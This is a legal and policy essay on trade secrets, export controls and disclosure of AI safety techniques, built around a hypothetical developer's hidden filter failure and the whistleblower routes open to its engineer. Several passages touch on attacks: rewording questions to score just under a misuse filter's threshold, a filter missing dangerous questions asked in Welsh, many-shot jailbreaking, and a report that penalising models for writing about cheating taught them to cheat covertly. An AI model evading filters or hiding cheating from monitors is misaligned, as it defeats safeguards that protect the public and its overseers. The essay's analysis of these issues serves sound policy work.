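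The owner's permission makes no difference, so Alder would need a licence to send a controlled method even to its own office abroad. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone knowingly sent controlled technology abroad without a licence. Unlike under the Economic Espionage Act, they would not have to prove that the technology was a trade secret or that the sender meant to benefit a foreign government.

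In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted weights that a developer had already published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, shortly before companies had to comply. Even if the rule had survived, it would not have covered most training methods.

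Officials would find it hard to write a control on methods, because they would have to describe the method in a public rule without giving it away, and revise the rule as the field moved on. If Alder's rivals need nine months to find a method, a rule that takes a year to write will arrive too late. A threshold based on computing also goes out of date, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer calculations.

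Losing researchers could do even more harm, because many of the leading AI researchers in the United States began their studies in China. Those without green cards might need a licence to take part in ordinary meetings. Some would leave and take their knowledge with them.

The United States tried to control the export of strong encryption software in the 1990s. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in a book, which they could lawfully send abroad, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. The government had relaxed most of the controls by 2000. Export of an AI training method might be even harder to control, because its description could be much shorter than PGP's source code.

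### Classification

The strictest option would be to classify AI know-how as a state secret. Under the executive order that governs most American classification, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They could classify a method that Alder developed under a military contract, but generally not one whose development it funded itself.

The Atomic Energy Act goes further. It treats information about designing nuclear weapons or producing the material for them as "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 2001, the Department of Energy used the Act to classify a laser method for enriching uranium that Silex, a private Australian company, had developed. Under a similar law for AI, Alder's researchers could commit a crime by discussing their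 own discovery with a colleague who had no security clearance.

Such a law could also apply to independent discovery, which trade secret law permits, so Cedar might find the same method honestly and still be unable to publish it. This would slow the spread of dangerous knowledge more effectively than any lawsuit, but it would stop researchers from checking one another's work and keep out most foreign staff. Clearances can take many months, and by then a method with a nine-month lead would be common knowledge in countries that had not classified it.

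American courts might not allow the government to enforce such a law against publishers. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule is compatible with freedom of speech.

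Classification does not reliably stop spies, either. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with full access to the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy. The Manhattan Project had armed guards, censored its scientists' letters and divided work so that most people knew only their own part. An AI company with an open office and a chat channel for each project would find it very hard to protect its secrets better than that.

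### What trade secret law can do without state control

Trade secret law avoids most of these drawbacks. Officials do not have to decide in advance which research matters, list controlled methods or approve anyone's staff. Alder can protect a discovery from the day it makes it, and Cedar remains free to make the same discovery by honest means. Alder can also publish without anyone's permission if it decides that would do more good than secrecy.

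The law also rewards companies for guarding their information. Alder has no claim unless it took reasonable measures, and better measures make the claim more valuable. Logs that double the chance of catching a thief also double the expected penalty for any employee considering copying a file. This added deterrence gives companies a reason to invest in security without a regulator telling them what to buy. For a training method whose theft would hurt only Alder's profits, this is a convincing case for leaving protection to the company and the courts.

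The argument for leaving security to the owner is much less convincing when a theft would hurt other people. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a thief will steal the weights of an AI company's best model, and the theft would cost the company $100 million. The company should be willing to spend up to $10 million to remove that risk. If the theft would also lead to an attack on hospital computers that causes $1 billion of damage, removing the risk would be worth up to $110 million to society. The company would still have a reason to spend only $10 million, because trade secret law bases damages on the owner's loss and the taker's gain, not the harm to the hospitals. A legal duty to secure the most dangerous models can cover that gap without restricting what the company's researchers may say to one another.

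## Safety techniques: secrecy, reporting and sharing

Trade secret law sets the same conditions for a safety technique as for any other trade secret, although the effects of secrecy can be very different. If Alder hides a better way to teach models mathematics, its rivals lose some sales, but members of the public may get hurt if it hides a better way to stop models from helping poisoners. The condition that causes the most trouble for safety techniques is that the information must be valuable because it is secret.

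### Whether a safety technique has value as a secret

A training method that makes a model more reliable meets this condition easily. Suppose Alder finds a way to make its model invent facts half as often. Hospitals and banks will pay more for that model, and Cedar could win some of those customers if it knew the method. Many safety techniques also improve the product. In 2022, OpenAI published a method for training models on people's ratings of their answers, partly to make the models safer. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

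A misuse filter is harder to classify. Suppose Alder's filter scores each question about toxins and blocks those above 0.8. An attacker who knew the threshold and could see the scores could reword a question until it scored 0.79. The filter clearly depends on secrecy, but the federal definition concerns value to people who could profit from the information, and most attackers would not use the threshold to make money. Courts have faced a similar problem with passwords. In *State Analysis v. American Financial Services* (2009), a federal court in Virginia held that database passwords were not trade secrets because they had no value apart from what they unlocked. Alder's threshold looks much like a password. The examples used to train the filter are a better candidate for protection. If Alder paid chemists $3 million to write them, Cedar could save that money by using them to train its own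 filter.

Some test results embarrass their owner. Suppose a test shows that Alder's filter misses 40% of dangerous questions when people ask them in Welsh. Alder would lose customers if this came out, but only because of the bad publicity. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA*, a 1983 case about safety tests on artificial eye lenses, a federal appeals court said that competitive harm means harm from rivals using the information, not embarrassment. The case concerned public records law, so it does not bind a court hearing a trade secret claim, but its reasoning applies well to one. Monsanto's safety data were different because competitors could have used them to get their own products approved.

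The 40% figure alone is therefore probably not a trade secret, though the set of test questions may be. But Alder could argue that even the figure would save Cedar from repeating a mistake. An employee who wants to report the failure can't be sure which view a court would take.

### The argument for sharing

The case against keeping safety techniques secret runs as follows:

1. A safety technique lowers the risk from every model that uses it.
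2. If its owner keeps it secret, other developers adopt it later or never.
3. Until they do, their models contribute to harm that the technique would have prevented.
4. Most of that harm falls on people other than the owner.
5. Secrecy therefore has a public cost, which the owner has little reason to count.

To see how large the effect might be, suppose five developers, including Alder, each have models that contribute to ten serious incidents a month, and Alder's new filter prevents six of its ten. The other four developers would need nine months to build a similar filter, or one month if they could read how Alder's works. Suppose also that publication would help attackers enough to reduce the number of incidents prevented from six a month to three for each developer using the filter. The table shows how many incidents the filter would prevent over the nine months.

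| What Alder does | In Alder's model | In the four rivals' models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the filter secret | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| Publishes it | 27 | 96 | 123 |
| Tells only its rivals, in confidence | 54 | 192 | 246 |

On these invented numbers, publishing is better than secrecy even though it halves the filter's effect. Publishing would be worse only if the published filter prevented fewer than about 1.3 incidents a month. Telling the rivals in confidence is better still, if they can keep the secret.

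But the first premise is too broad. A filter tuned to Alder's model may work badly on Cedar's, and a separate filter adds little safety to a model that anyone can download, because users can run the model without it. A developer may also respond to a better filter by releasing a more dangerous model.

As for the second premise, publishing a technique does not ensure that anyone will pay to use it. Anthropic published a filter design called constitutional classifiers in early 2025. In its tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to extract forbidden answers from 86% to 4.4%, but made the model about 24% more expensive to run. A rival could read the paper and decide against using the filters to save money.

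Anthropic described the design of its filter, kept back much of the detail and invited the public to attack a demonstration. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying, and four got through all eight levels within a week. Most participants therefore failed to defeat the filter even though they knew how it worked. This was one test, run by the company that built the filter, but it suggests that a developer can often publish a design and withhold the threshold and training examples. Publishing a working attack that nobody can yet block is more dangerous. In 2024, Anthropic found that filling a long prompt with hundreds of fake conversations could get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and it told other developers in confidence before it told the public.

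Disclosure can also spread capabilities. The 2022 method became a standard step in building chatbots, including those of companies that cared little about safety. A malicious reader might likewise use a detailed report on how well a model can help with a virus to decide which parts of the work to give the model.

Suppose Alder's filter costs $20 million to develop and would bring in $30 million of business if Alder alone had it, but $5 million if everyone did. A law that made Alder publish would give it a commercial reason not to build the filter. The objection about investment is therefore a good argument against compulsory publication of expensive techniques, but a poor one for hiding warnings, which cost little to share. In March 2025, OpenAI published its finding that penalising a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning could teach the model to cheat without writing about it.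 Any developer who read that could avoid the mistake, and OpenAI still kept its models' raw reasoning from customers.

A company may also keep research secret because it makes its products look bad. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some "strategic" papers for six months. According to a researcher it quoted, the company had also blocked publication of work showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals. A person close to the company said it did not block papers on security flaws. If the researcher was right, neither the risk of attacks nor the cost of research would justify withholding the comparison.

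### An engineer reports a hidden test failure

Suppose Alder is a large developer in California, and an engineer whose job is to assess catastrophic risks runs the Welsh test on questions about nerve agents. The filter misses 40% of them. Alder releases the model anyway and publishes a report saying that the filter passed every test.

Alder has probably broken the law. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and forbids materially misleading statements about such risks. Alder may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity or public safety. It must then describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Alder could leave out the wording of the Welsh questions, but the redaction rule would not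 allow it to claim that the filter had passed.

However, Alder does not have to report the failure to the state as a "critical safety incident", because nobody has been hurt and the model did not deceive anyone. The state may learn of the failure only if the engineer discloses it.

The engineer first writes in confidence to California's Attorney General. The DTSA added an immunity for such reports, section 1833(b) in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage*. It protects individuals from liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". It also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal. SB 53 also bars developers from punishing covered employees for certain reports, or using contracts to prevent those reports.

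| Who hears about the test | Section 1833(b) immunity | SB 53 protection |
|---|---|---|
| A manager with authority over the engineer | Not needed, if the manager may see the result | Yes |
| California's Attorney General | Yes | Yes |
| The engineer's lawyer | Yes | Not listed |
| The EU's AI Office | Probably not, since it is not an American authority | Not listed |
| A journalist | No | Not listed |

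These protections have gaps even when the engineer reports to the right person. The federal immunity requires a suspected violation of law, and many safety failures break no law. SB 53 also protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk, even when no law has been broken. But the risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. SB 53 also protects only employees responsible for critical safety risks, so a salesperson who sees the test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

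Under the statute, the federal immunity covers disclosure but does not excuse obtaining material through unlawful access. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The judge refused to dismiss the case under the immunity because it was not yet clear what the documents contained or how the employee meant to use them, and ordered him to return them. Alder's engineer should report the test without copying the rest of the folder.

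SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on the investigation. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) calls the law's support for internal reporting a step forward. If Alder fires the engineer and the engineer shows that the report contributed to the decision, Alder must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer anyway.

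Suppose the engineer sees no action for six months and then calls a journalist. The Attorney General may be investigating, but California exempts these reports from its public records law and publishes only anonymised totals.

Neither statute protects that call. Alder could sue the engineer for misappropriation but would have to prove that the engineer disclosed a trade secret. That claim would probably fail if the engineer gave only the 40% figure, but it could well succeed if the engineer handed over the test questions. A claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement could cover the figure too, though a judge might refuse to enforce the agreement on public policy grounds.

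A journalist who publishes leaked trade secrets has more legal protection than the engineer who leaks them. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast a phone call that someone else had illegally recorded, because the call concerned a public issue. The Court expressly left open whether the same protection covers publishing trade secrets. In *Ford v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a website from publishing Ford's leaked documents, even though the site's owner had probably broken the state's trade secret law.

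There is a reasonable case for leaving journalists off the list, because an official can fix a problem quietly, while a newspaper might print enough about the Welsh questions for others to use them. But officials can also fail to act on a report. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Christopher Wylie risked liability under his nondisclosure agreements by talking to the press about Cambridge Analytica, and that federal inquiries followed.

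### New York and the European Union

An engineer in Alder's New York office would have less protection. The RAISE Act, the state's equivalent of SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final terms, in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), copy California's redaction rule almost word for word but give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's usual 15 days. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version dropped the whistleblower protections and outside audits in earlier drafts. The engineer would still be protected by the federal immunity and by New York's general labour law, which forbids retaliation against employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

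An engineer in Dublin would have more freedom to disclose a secret. Article 5 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive requires courts to reject a claim against someone who disclosed a secret while exercising freedom of expression, including freedom of the press. It also covers anyone who reveals misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. It does not limit who may receive the information.

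A separate EU directive of 2019 protects whistleblowers from retaliation, and it now covers breaches of the AI Act. To be protected, people who go public must normally have reported to an authority first and waited three months, or six in some cases, without adequate action. They may skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent. This seems better than the American arrangement, because officials get the first chance to act but people can still go public if the response is inadequate.

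Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep trade secrets confidential, including source code, except in the cases covered by Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive. They may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it. Alder therefore has a weaker excuse for refusing to show the AI Office a failed test. But if officials find in Alder's files the fix that Cedar's model needs, they generally can't pass it on.

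### Secrecy as a barrier to evidence

People outside government have a harder time getting information. Suppose someone poisons a family with help from Alder's model, and the survivors sue. To show that Alder was careless, they need the Welsh test, but they don't know that it exists.

A court wants a good reason before it orders a company to hand over information, but the reason is often in that information. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) call this a "Catch-22" in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. They found that disputes over access to information often decide early on whether a case can go ahead.

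Cen and colleagues' clearest figures come from criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample came from a particular person. Defendants wanted to examine its source code, but courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 proceedings the researchers found. In one of them, a California court thought that published descriptions of the method and existing studies were enough without the source code, although the program's developer had a financial interest and had produced much of that evidence.

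In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered access to a program's source code, partly because of what had happened with a similar program called FST. An audit found that FST left out some of the data in a way that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Nobody could have learned this from the description of FST's method, and the audit found it only after another judge ordered the release of the code.

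Companies answer that a court can judge a system by its results and by published studies, and that releasing the details would help competitors. In a copyright case about Llama 2, Meta said it withheld its data mixes "for competitive reasons". Companies also cite users' privacy and the burden of searching. News publishers suing OpenAI asked it to admit or deny facts about its training data, and OpenAI objected that it would have to answer nearly 500 million separate requests.

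The points about cost and competitors are sometimes fair. But courts can issue protective orders, so secrecy is usually a reason to control access rather than refuse it. Cen and colleagues suggest that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, Alder could keep its filter's code secret and let the family's expert send the filter 10,000 test questions under supervision. This would show how often the filter fails today, but the family would still need Alder's internal records to find out whether Alder knew about the failures at the time.

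### Sharing in confidence

The best result in the table above came from telling rivals but not the public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has built a similar system. Its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

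The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. If Alder and Cedar were members, Alder could tell Cedar about the Welsh questions, and Cedar could use them to test its own filter or create training examples that close the gap. Cedar could not use them to improve its model's Welsh for paying customers.

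Trade secret law makes this kind of sharing less risky, because Cedar has promised confidentiality and may commit misappropriation if it goes beyond the permitted uses. But Alder would struggle to prove misappropriation, as it would with a former employee.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. It said these exchanges had made members' models safer but gave no figures. The Forum also plans to share tools that it considers too sensitive to publish. Outsiders can check little of this. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell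 how members would enforce it. The commenter also thinks companies might be more willing to share sensitive safety research privately than to publish it.

The agreement is also narrow. It covers flaws and threats more clearly than finished techniques, so Alder could warn Cedar about the Welsh questions and keep its own fix secret. In May 2026, sharing was still limited to the six members, which left out xAI and every Chinese developer. The Forum wants to bring in other companies. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to regulatory reporting duties. That is probably true, but a company that warns its competitors about a serious danger should have to tell the authorities too.

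Outside auditors offer another way to look behind the secrecy. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour.
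2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

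An auditor can see what a company would never publish, because the auditor can promise confidentiality. An audit's usefulness depends on how much access the auditor has. An auditor who reads only Alder's summaries would learn that the filter passed, while one who could run new tests might find the problem with Welsh. Under the accord, the auditor reports findings to the board, not to a regulator or the public, and the company chooses and presumably pays the auditor. If the board ignored the Welsh test, the auditor could still report a suspected violation of law to officials in confidence, because section 1833(b) protects any individual. SB 53's protection against retaliation would probably not apply, since it covers employees.

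The same firm might audit both Alder and Cedar. If Alder had fixed its filter, the auditor could not tell Cedar how the fix worked without breaking its promise to Alder. But it could test Cedar's model with its own Welsh questions and tell Cedar how many got through.
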